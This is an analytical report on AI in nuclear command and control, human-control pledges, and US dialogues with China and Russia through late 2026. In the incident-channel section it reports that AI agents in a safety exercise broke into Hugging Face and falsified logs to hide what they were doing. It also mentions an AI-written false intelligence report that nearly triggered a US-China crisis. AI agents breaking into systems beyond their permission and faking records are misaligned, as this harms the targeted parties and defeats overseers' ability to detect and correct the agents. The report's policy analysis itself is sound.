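The president gets those minutes only if the government leaves them to him. It could instead use them for a more elaborate attack plan or a policy of launching earlier. An enemy who saw that the United States could react in two minutes might speed up its own forces. Correll's warning about shorter decision times and Cotton's promise of faster decisions concern the same technology, used by opposing sides.

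AI that improves warning can also improve the search for targets. Shanahan was particularly worried about systems that could reliably find mobile missile launchers or submarines at sea. Such tracking would undermine crisis stability even if every warning system worked perfectly. He expected the risks of faster nuclear decisions or less human involvement in launches to outweigh the benefits. He saw clear value and little risk in other uses, such as warhead design and safety.

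Agahi cited a strike in a conventional war as an example of what can happen when a military relies on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. On 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, the strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The comparison has limits, because choosing targets from intelligence files is a different task from recognizing a missile launch. Choosing targets this way is closer to early warning in the broad sense than to detecting launches or combining sensor data.

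The commission's exception is therefore easiest to defend for narrow questions of physical fact, such as whether a heat source is a rocket or whether a sensor is faulty, because engineers can test the software against thousands of recorded events. The exception is harder to defend for software that estimates an enemy's intentions or ranks a president's options, because there are very few real cases to test it on and officers would find its mistakes hardest to notice. Even with a narrow filter, an enemy who learned what it discards could try to make missiles that look the same.

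### Ways to make human control work

The principle that humans must control nuclear use has no agreed meaning in practice. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, pointed out that governments and experts have no shared definitions of "human in the loop" or "meaningful human control". Most recent proposals try to turn the principle into things that someone can inspect.

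A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear forces and related systems to find ways an accident, a misunderstanding or an unauthorized person could lead to nuclear use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central, and that testing can adequately validate the technology. It wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that account for AI. The group has campaigned for fail-safe reviews for years, so it would probably recommend them for most problems, but its point about testing is sound.

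In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2022, Congress ordered a review of the safety, security and reliability of US nuclear weapons, command and control, and warning systems. No findings are known to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers examined AI or what the Pentagon changed as a result. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of weaknesses would help an attacker, but an unpublished review can't reassure other governments. The commission had not asked for such a review in Chapter 4 of its report, and no link between the report and the review is known.

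The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, required "rigorous" checks of hardware and software and realistic operational tests. The directive may not cover missile-warning software, because that software is not a weapon. The article, by a former chief AI officer of the agency that analyzes US satellite imagery, argued that the government should approve each model for a specific use, with statistical evidence, instead of declaring it safe in general.

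Rare false alarms are also hard to test for. To be 95 percent confident that a system gives a false alarm no more than once in 100,000 days, testers would need to watch it for about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without one. They can replay recorded data much faster, but the recordings contain only past events, such as clouds, meteors and broken cables. The overlap between two systems' false alarms is easier to measure. Testers could collect or simulate 300 events that cause a false alarm in one system and check whether any of them also causes one in the other. If none does, they can be 95 percent confident that the overlap is below about 1 percent for events of that kind. In the invented example, depending on this overlap, two alarms could mean that an attack is nearly certain or only about as likely as not.

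Shanahan proposed that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also wanted studies of how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, exercises in which one team tries to make the systems fail, and clear limits on what AI agents may do. Disclosure would take few resources and would have let an officer discount two reports that came from the same model. But it would be hard to keep up, since an analyst may summarize a summary without knowing that AI wrote it. In his 2026 speech, Shanahan said he hoped the coming meeting between Trump and Xi would begin turning the principle of human control into concrete measures.

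In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial, the group's director, Daryl Kimball, argued that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. He warned that commanders under pressure may be given a list of responses written by an algorithm and overlook options not on it. He proposed that military officials in every nuclear-armed state report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations and on their safeguards, and that independent auditors check them. He did not say who would receive the reports or choose the auditors. In the United States, congressional committees with security clearances could do both, but Russia and China seem much less likely to let anyone inspect their warning software.

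People also need practice in disagreeing with the software. A 2026 RAND study for the British Foreign Office concluded that personnel must keep the skills to challenge machine outputs and to work when systems fail. The study dealt with non-nuclear command systems, but warning crews could apply the advice directly. Instructors could feed convincing false attacks into exercises, including some in which two sensors show the same attack, so that officers see the software fail before a real crisis.

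The Arms Control Association also urged nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would do more for human control than any change to the software, because most of the pressure to trust a warning comes from having only a few minutes to act on it. However, a president who waited might lose the land-based missiles, and some officials believe that a policy of waiting would make an enemy more tempted to attack them.

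## The proposed dialogue with China

NSCAI's second recommendation was to discuss with Russia and China how AI affects crisis stability. With Russia, the United States could use an existing forum, the Strategic Security Dialogue, in which officials from several departments tried to clear up misunderstandings that might lead to war. China had resisted American attempts to set up a similar forum "for nearly a decade", NSCAI wrote. By late November 2026 the US and Chinese governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. But economic officials have led these talks, and no public account shows them discussing how a war might escalate.

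### What the commission wanted to discuss

The commission wanted military, diplomatic and security officials from both countries to take part. American officials would explain how an unsafe AI system could cause unwanted escalation and stress the need for rigorous testing. Each side would also describe where it thought a conventional war might escalate quickly, so that the other could better predict its reactions in a crisis.

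The discussion of escalation could be the most useful part of the dialogue and also the hardest. If Chinese officers said they would treat an attack on certain radars as the start of an attack on their nuclear missiles, American planners could program their drones to leave those radars alone. But the officers would also have revealed which radars matter most, and a hostile government could attack everything else with more confidence. Officials might have to begin by discussing broad types of target instead of specific ones.

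The commission hoped that this dialogue would eventually lead to a permanent one on confidence-building measures for autonomous weapons. Such measures are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that make each side's conduct easier for the other to understand.

The commission had some reason to think China's attitude was changing. During the previous year, Chinese experts had taken an active part in several Track II dialogues on the safety of military AI. In a Track II dialogue, experts from two countries meet without speaking for their governments. The commission read this participation as a possible sign that Beijing wanted official talks. But Chinese participants had hesitated over the nuclear pledge in Track II talks like these.

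Both observations make sense if China was willing to discuss AI in weapons but not its nuclear forces. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational nuclear warheads, while the United States had 1,770 deployed, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. A country with a smaller arsenal depends more on hiding it, so discussing nuclear plans frankly may look riskier to China than to the United States.

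### The first talks

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Its work helps inform official discussions, according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The commission did not name the Track II dialogues it had in mind, but this may well have been one of them.

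Beijing expressed concerns similar to the commission's in an official position paper on military AI in 2021. The paper, quoted in a War on the Rocks article (2026), warned of strategic miscalculation, "escalation of conflicts" and damage to the global strategic balance. However, a government can publish such concerns without being ready to discuss its own weapons.

American and Chinese officials briefly resumed talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but these stalled, and a senior US official publicly complained about China's lack of response. The two governments held their first formal talks on AI separately, in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Financial reported that the AI talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions.

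### The Lima statement

President Biden held his last meeting with Xi while in office in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. An official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. China had not said this before, according to *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report carried by KIOS.

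The Lima sentence is closer in scope to the commission's rule than the American pledge of 2022 was, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it requires only that humans keep control over that decision, whereas the commission wanted humans to make it. A government could claim to have kept human control even if a computer made the launch decision and a general had one minute to cancel it.

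Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, said on ChinaTalk that the United States had spent a couple of years trying to get such a statement from China. He called the result much simpler and less expansive than the American version. "I wouldn't call it an agreement," he said, though he thought it showed that both countries had the same intent. He considers it a win in arms control diplomacy with China when both governments include the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. Chris McGuire, his former colleague, said that Chinese officials are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

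The Lima statement is the nearest thing to the Chinese commitment that the commission sought in its first recommendation. On the American side, the only evidence linking the statement to the commission is McGuire's account of how the 2022 pledge and the plan to seek a Chinese one came about. He did not say on ChinaTalk whether he had worked for the commission. If he had, the link would be much firmer, because he suggested the pledge inside the White House and would have brought the idea from the commission. Nothing suggests that China agreed because of the commission.

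Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an important first step on a long-term risk. The two presidents announced no further measures, and Biden left office two months later.

### From Busan to Washington

President Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could work together, along with money laundering and infectious diseases, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025).

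AI attracted much more attention before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, but the official results are unclear. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026), Wang said the presidents had agreed on more exchanges in several fields, including military relations, but he did not mention AI. According to a more optimistic article from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026), the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for strategic dialogue.

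In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. American officials there proposed a dialogue through which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. Bessent said he wanted the two leading AI powers to move from opacity toward more transparency.

Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their accounts differ in several details:

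- The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) it is the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
- The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.
- In the American text the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and in the Chinese text in November.
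- China's account of the presidents' meeting included the principle that "AI must be kept under human control" and a call to prevent its misuse. The American passages that War on the Rocks quoted contain neither.

The dispute over the name does little harm as long as both sides mean the same technology. The last difference matters more, because China had put human control in writing as a general principle and the United States apparently had not. Neither Xinhua's list nor the quoted American passages repeated the nuclear sentence from Lima.

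Separately from the AI dialogue, China announced that the two countries' armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". During the visit, Xi had asked for regular contact between the armed forces, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*. The memorandum is closer to the military involvement the commission wanted, but none of the announced details connects it with AI.

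CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its lead. A notification channel does not require slowing down or sharing technology. But an honest report of an accident may have to include some technical detail about the system that caused it, and American officials could take Trump's remarks as a reason to withhold that detail.

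### How the incident channel might work

The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Experts supplied some of the missing details in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to deal with serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack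 that shuts down a hospital.

A recent accident shows why the first step matters. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide what they were doing. According to OpenAI, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the agents had broken into a Chinese government network instead, American officials could not have used a hotline to explain the attack in its first hours, because they would not have known about it.

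Most of these examples involve civilian systems, but the commission was worried about military ones. Armed forces are much less likely to report their own malfunctions. A navy that tells a rival its drone boats fired by mistake also reveals a weakness in the boats. Melanie Sisson of Brookings came closest to the commission's concern when she said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command and control should quickly reach the leaders of both countries.

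### Shenzhen

On 10 November 2026 Bessent gave more detail about the dialogue in a speech in New York. He said it was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command of the technology. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue.

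No separate session of the dialogue in November is publicly known. The meeting between Trump and Xi on 19 November, during the yearly summit of Asia-Pacific economies, may have served as the promised exchange. It lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and farm exports, so the presidents can't have gone far into AI. (They also held a three-way meeting with President Putin of Russia.)

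Bessent, who had attended the talks, called for human involvement in a CNBC interview the next day and said that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second statement is somewhat stronger because it rules out a system that acts alone, but it leaves "major" undefined. If a machine sank one patrol boat without orders, Washington might not consider the action major, but the government that owned the boat might.

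The Chinese account does not confirm this. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relied on Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". He said nothing specific about military use. About a week later, VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding Bessent described. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

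| Meeting | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same point |
| Washington, September 2026 | "SI" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel; AI under human control |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: no autonomy for major military actions; Trump: "joint guardrails" | AI always under human control; nothing specific on military use |

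The Lima statement is therefore still the firmest of the three on the use of force, even though it is the narrowest. If Bessent was right, the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen to something much broader that would also cover conventional attacks. But China's official account contains only the general principle of human control, and the American source for the broader commitment is a television interview. The presidents plan to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, which is their next chance to put the understanding in writing.

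### How this compares with the request

The talks with China take place at a higher level than the commission's proposal required. The commission modeled its proposal on the US-Russia dialogue, which a US deputy secretary of state and a Russian deputy foreign minister led in 2019. The US and Chinese presidents have discussed AI with each other, and a cabinet secretary and a vice premier prepared the September agreement. Senior officials can settle a dispute quickly, but they have little time for details such as how a drone identifies a target.

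Bessent and He are also responsible for economic policy. The commission wanted military, diplomatic and security officials, but no public account shows any military officers taking part in the AI dialogue. The arrangement doesn't fit China's bureaucracy well either, because the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which handles nuclear weapons issues, is also formally responsible for AI. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for AI. The Straits Times named the National Security Council, the State Department and the Pentagon among them, but not the Treasury.

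The September announcements included one further exchange but no schedule for any after it. Trump and Xi have kept AI on the agenda by meeting often in 2026, but this arrangement depends on their personal relationship. A dialogue with fixed dates and its own staff would be more likely to continue after one of them leaves office or the two fall out.

The talks differ most from the commission's proposal in their subject matter. Bessent, like the commission, was interested in testing, but of advanced commercial models rather than weapons. Only the Shenzhen understanding, as he described it, deals directly with military AI. No public account shows the two sides discussing where a conventional war might turn nuclear, which was the part of the proposal most directly about crisis stability.

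The AI dialogue and the incident channel resemble what the commission recommended, but no official account credits the commission with either. The commission itself described a strategic dialogue in which officers and diplomats would discuss escalation, and the only follow-up found is the brief nuclear talks of 2023.

### The proposals of Sisson and Jiang

Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University, took part in the Brookings and Tsinghua dialogue and published more specific ideas shortly before the September summit. Both were concerned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked it.

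Sisson proposed that only humans have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command and control or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI that decides on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and healthcare networks. He also asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

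These rules would cover cyberattacks on warning networks, which the human-authority pledge leaves out. Such an attack is not a nuclear launch, but it could convince the victim that one is coming. However, if the rules led Chinese officials to believe that only an American commander could start such an attack, they might think an accidental one had been ordered.

Jiang's other proposal, a military hotline for AI incidents, would help with this problem. One government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. The difficulty is that an attacker would have good reason to say the same thing. Suppose an unexplained intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and a government whose system has malfunctioned always calls to explain. If *q* is the share of attackers who would send the same message, the chance that the intrusion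 was an accident after such a message is:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

If every attacker would make the call to gain time, *q* is 1 and the chance of an accident stays at 50 percent, so the other side learns nothing from the call. If the caller also hands over the means to shut down the intruding software, and only one attacker in ten would do that, the chance of an accident rises to about 91 percent. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that the two governments should agree in advance on what evidence a caller will provide, as well as a telephone number.

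A hotline also works only if someone answers it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University has questioned the value of the existing military hotline, because Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023 after a suspected Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States. She wrote that Chinese officials avoid contact until their top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days or longer. That is far too slow for an incident that leaves minutes to decide. Jiang's third type of message is a partial way around this delay, because a duty officer can report that an operation is still under investigation without admitting anything. Beijing might let junior officers send that message without waiting for approval.

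Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The September agreement on an incident channel came soon after they were published, but the US Treasury was already working on its own channel, and there is no public evidence that the agreement came from Sisson or Jiang.

### Clarity without limits

Skeptics can point out that the two governments have defined almost nothing, cannot check each other's compliance, and are still putting AI into their armed forces. Lora Saalman, a researcher associated with SIPRI, called the Lima principle an important point of agreement but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that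 the Chinese military wanted to use AI to decide and act faster than its opponents.

This criticism is weaker if the talks were never meant to limit anything. The article in War on the Rocks argued that they should be judged as confidence-building measures instead of arms control. Such measures are meant to keep one side from misreading the other, and they can work while both keep building weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and American leaders used it to avoid misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries agreed to create permanent centers for reducing nuclear risk, and from 2013 the centers' successors could also handle cyber incidents.

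The Cold War comparison supports the incident channel, provided both sides answer it, but offers less support for the understanding Bessent described in Shenzhen. Either side can use a hotline when it is worried, without agreeing on what counts as a crisis. But a promise not to let AI carry out "major military actions" gives a rival little clarity if the two governments disagree about what the words mean. If China deployed a swarm of drones that picked their own targets after a human switched them on, American officials would not know whether this broke the promise.

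Voluntary measures are also easy to abandon. Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under one such arrangement in 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. War on the Rocks argued, however, that a break with expected behavior can serve as an early warning. A breach can serve this purpose only if the rule was clear enough for others to notice it.

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could achieve. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to accept restraint. He still saw value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University likewise thought a conversation about how each country sees the risks was the most realistic short-term goal.

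Such a conversation could cover errors that no incident channel would catch. According to War on the Rocks, a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran. The article mentioned the episode only in passing, so it is hard to judge how close the two countries came. An error of this kind arises inside one government, so its rival would have nothing to report, and the first government would have to doubt its own intelligence and ask its rival.

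Liao complained that experts still lack concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. American and Chinese officers could work on such scenarios together using invented countries and weapons, which would let them compare reactions without revealing their real plans.

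## The proposed dialogue with Russia

Talks with Russia, half of the commission's second recommendation, looked easier to arrange than talks with China. The United States and Russia already had a suitable forum and only needed to add AI to its agenda, while the United States and China had none. But the United States suspended the forum with Russia in February 2022, eleven months after the commission's final report, and the talks with China have since gone much further.

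### The channel in 2019 and 2020

The Strategic Security Dialogue had traditionally dealt with nuclear arms control and doctrine, but NSCAI noted that officials had recently also used it to discuss emerging technologies and space security. It cited a July 2019 meeting between John Sullivan, the US deputy secretary of state, and Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, and a July 2020 exchange on space.

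Adding AI to the dialogue with Russia would have been fairly simple, because the delegations knew each other and the dialogue's stated purpose already included making inadvertent escalation less likely. With China, officials would first have had to settle who would attend and what they could discuss. In June 2020 the United States invited China to join its arms talks with Russia in Vienna, but China did not attend.

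A disadvantage of an old agenda is that AI would have had to compete with old disputes for time. Russia wanted to talk about American missile defenses, and the United States wanted to talk about Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and new delivery systems.

### Eight months of talks

Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and agreed to resume the talks under a slightly different name, the Strategic Stability Dialogue. Their short joint statement repeated the 1985 US-Soviet declaration that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It said the dialogue would lay the groundwork for future arms control and risk reduction measures, but it did not mention AI.

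Ryabkov and Wendy Sherman, the new US deputy secretary of state, led rounds of talks in Geneva on 28 July and 30 September. At the second round, the delegations created two working groups, one on the principles and objectives of future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second group's title was broad enough to include software that assesses missile warnings or attacks command networks. The joint statement on the working groups did not mention AI either, although someone may have raised it in the talks, which were confidential.

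Sherman and Ryabkov met again in January 2022, but by then the subject was Russia's demand that NATO stop expanding and pull back forces from Eastern Europe. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the United States suspended the dialogue.

There is no public sign that the commission influenced the revival of these talks, since the forum predated its report and neither president credited the commission. If anyone followed the advice to discuss AI there, they did so in private during the eight months between the summit and the invasion.

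In early January 2022, Russia had also joined the United States, China, France and Britain in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. Within weeks of the invasion, Putin put his nuclear forces on a higher state of readiness and warned other countries not to interfere. He did not break the declaration, because he started no nuclear war. But the episode shows how little such a general statement restrains a government that wants to make nuclear threats, and the commission was asking Russia for another statement that nobody could enforce.

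### Later offers and the end of New START

Biden said in August 2022 that he was ready to negotiate a successor to New START, the 2010 treaty that limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and allowed inspections. Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine.

In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia arms control talks without preconditions. In the same speech he suggested measures for the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia. One was to keep a human in the loop for the command, control and employment of nuclear weapons. The White House thus publicly proposed a version of the pledge to Russia, but only as one of several measures for all five governments. Sullivan did not credit the commission, so his proposal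 parallels its recommendation but can't be assumed to result from it.

In January 2024, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, turned down the American offer of arms talks. He said Russia could not discuss nuclear arms separately from the war while the United States was arming Ukraine. He rejected the talks as a whole, so his answer doesn't show what Russia thinks about human control.

New START expired in February 2026. In their article on automated threats, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that Russia "bears most of the responsibility". Russia had blocked inspections and then suspended its participation, which supports their view. But the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two countries had used in 2021, so it would have ended in 2026 anyway. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but no formal agreement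 followed.

Under New START, American and Russian officials met twice a year, exchanged data on missiles and bombers, and notified each other when these moved. Most of this had already stopped in 2023, before the treaty expired. The treaty never covered who or what could order a launch, so its expiry removed no rule about AI. But the two countries lost their routine contact, and a proposal about launch procedures is easier to discuss at a regular meeting than when officials have to arrange a summit first.

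### What Russia says about launch authority

Russia's published nuclear doctrine, which Putin approved in 2020 and revised in November 2024, states that the president of Russia decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon handbook has a nearly identical sentence, which the commission wanted to reinforce with a statement excluding AI. By that standard, the Russian sentence isn't a pledge to exclude AI either.

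The doctrine does not mention AI or specify what happens if the president is dead or cannot be reached. It also does not stop him from approving an automatic launch in advance, so it would permit even a fully automatic version of Perimeter, the Soviet backup system.

The 2024 revision also made warning systems more important. The older text listed reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. The new one added reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or other aerial weapons had taken off and were crossing the border. A ballistic missile follows a predictable path, but a drone can turn back, and radar may not show whether it is armed. If software classified the radar tracks, its errors could affect whether the president believed that one of these conditions had been met.

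In United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, Russia has accepted that human control is an important limit but insisted that each state choose its own form of control. If the same approach applied to nuclear launch, a government could count almost any arrangement as human control. Russia has also voted against a UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, though this does not necessarily mean that it rejects the principle behind the resolution.

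Putin spoke about AI again at a conference in Russia in late November 2026. According to Kurir's *Rusija ne sme da dozvoli da se nove tehnologije koriste protiv njenih*, he called it a tool that could become even more powerful in human hands, for creating and for doing harm, including militarily. He did not promise to keep it away from nuclear launch. His main concern was dependence on foreign technology. He warned that someone abroad might "press the button" and shut Russian systems down, or secretly use the software for their own purposes. This concern is a good argument for the pledge, since a government would especially not want software that an enemy might control in a launch system. Putin did not make that argument, and he could also address the concern by using only Russian software.

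Russia may have more reason than the United States to keep some automation. Introducing its discussion, ChinaTalk said that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does". A likely reason is that Russia depends more on land-based missiles, which an enemy can target, and has long feared losing its leaders in a first strike. Russia could keep some automation and still make the pledge, but its officials would have to decide how much to reveal about a system they rarely discuss.

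### Three presidents in Shenzhen

Trump and Putin held talks in Alaska in August 2025 and did not meet again until 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). They spoke alone for about 40 minutes before Xi joined them for the first meeting between the leaders of the three countries. That meeting lasted about an hour and a half.

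A few days earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that the three might discuss AI in critical weapon systems. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at a Moscow institute of international relations, told the Russian news site Lenta.ru that such a discussion would be inadvisable there.

Putin told reporters that the three leaders had discussed the threats AI creates and had broadly agreed to pay attention to "certain areas" of its use to prevent security threats, according to the Russian news agency Prime. He did not say which areas. iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* carried the same remark, citing the New York Times.

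The written declaration leaves out AI. The full text, in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. In the point on nuclear weapons, the presidents repeated the formula about nuclear war and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

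The presidents discussed both AI and nuclear risk, but no public account shows anyone raising the use of AI in nuclear command, and nothing they published connects the two topics. The understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions does not include Russia. Treasury Secretary Bessent attributed it only to Trump and Xi, and in Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) he mentioned Putin only in connection with the war in Ukraine.

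The promised dialogue is still the best opportunity since 2022 for what the commission wanted. It has no timetable, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. After the 2021 Geneva summit, officials held a first round of talks within six weeks and had working groups after fifteen. At that pace, the new dialogue would begin around New Year and have working groups in early March 2027.

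Putin described the meeting more modestly. He said it had "laid the groundwork for further agreements", according to Sputnik's *International Security Largely Depends on Russia, China, US* (2026). But Fakti.bg's *Putin Calls Meeting with Trump and Xi Productive and Makes Important Admission* reported that he also said it had no ambitious goals, that nobody would be forced to carry out its decisions, and that the three had not agreed to meet regularly. He said he would consider attending the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

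Kang wrote in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis communication mechanism for all three powers. Neither is in the declaration. A three-way line would help with an AI accident whose origin is unclear. If an unknown program disrupted a Russian warning radar, Moscow could ask Washington and Beijing at the same time instead of guessing which of them to suspect.

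Trump wants a treaty that reduces the American, Russian and Chinese arsenals. China has refused to join such talks because it has over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, by the estimates Kang cited. That objection does not apply to the human-authority pledge, which requires no country to give up warheads and is the same commitment whatever the size of its arsenal. The three governments could therefore agree on the pledge long before they agree on warhead limits.

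### Pressure on Moscow

The commission wanted an international campaign to condemn Russia and China if neither would make the pledge. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged both to match the American, British and French commitments. The appeal did not condemn either country and fell well short of the campaign the commission described. Western governments put heavy pressure on Russia in these years through sanctions and UN votes, but that pressure was over Ukraine.

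Six months after the appeal, China joined the Lima statement, leaving Russia as the only one of the three countries without a statement on human control of nuclear use. The commission had not planned for this. By November 2026 President Trump was signing a joint declaration with Putin and calling him "my friend", so a campaign to shame Russia over launch procedures seems unlikely while Trump is in office.

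The Chinese statement cannot make up for a missing Russian one. Suppose a state in the assurance game has two rivals and is in danger if either of them automates its launch decisions. It should then refrain from automating its own only if the chance that both rivals refrain is above one half. If it is 90 percent sure that one rival will refrain, and the two decide independently, it must be at least 56 percent sure of the other (0.5 / 0.9). Even if it were certain about China, it would still need to be more than 50 percent sure of Russia, the same threshold as if Russia were its only rival.

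### How much the war explains

The war led to the suspension of the dialogue in 2022 and, by Lavrov's account, to Russia's refusal to resume arms talks in 2024. Schwartz and Horowitz report that US intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that a country losing a conventional war may be tempted to automate its nuclear threats. So the war halted the talks when a conventional conflict seemed most likely to turn nuclear, which was the subject the commission had wanted the two sides to discuss.

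The invasion of Ukraine doesn't explain why AI was missing from the published results of 2021, when the dialogue was working. Russia's main complaints also predate the invasion and go beyond Ukraine. In May 2025 Russia and China issued a joint statement criticizing American military bases near other nuclear powers and the planned "Golden Dome" missile defense, according to ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025). They objected in particular to work on "left-of-launch" methods, which destroy or disable missiles and their supporting facilities before launch. A government that fears such an attack has a motive to automate retaliation, and a ceasefire in Ukraine would not remove that motive.

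These complaints cannot be the whole explanation either, because China signed them too and still agreed to the Lima statement and to talks on AI. Two differences between China and Russia probably matter more. China is not known to have anything like Perimeter, so a promise about human control is less awkward for it. And the United States talks to China about AI because China is its closest competitor in AI. Frudd reported that Trump told reporters after the summit that China was second and suggested that no other country was close.

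Choosing a partner by how advanced its AI is makes sense for commercial AI but is a poor approach for nuclear launch, since a simple automatic trigger doesn't need advanced AI. Russia also has about eight times as many warheads as China.

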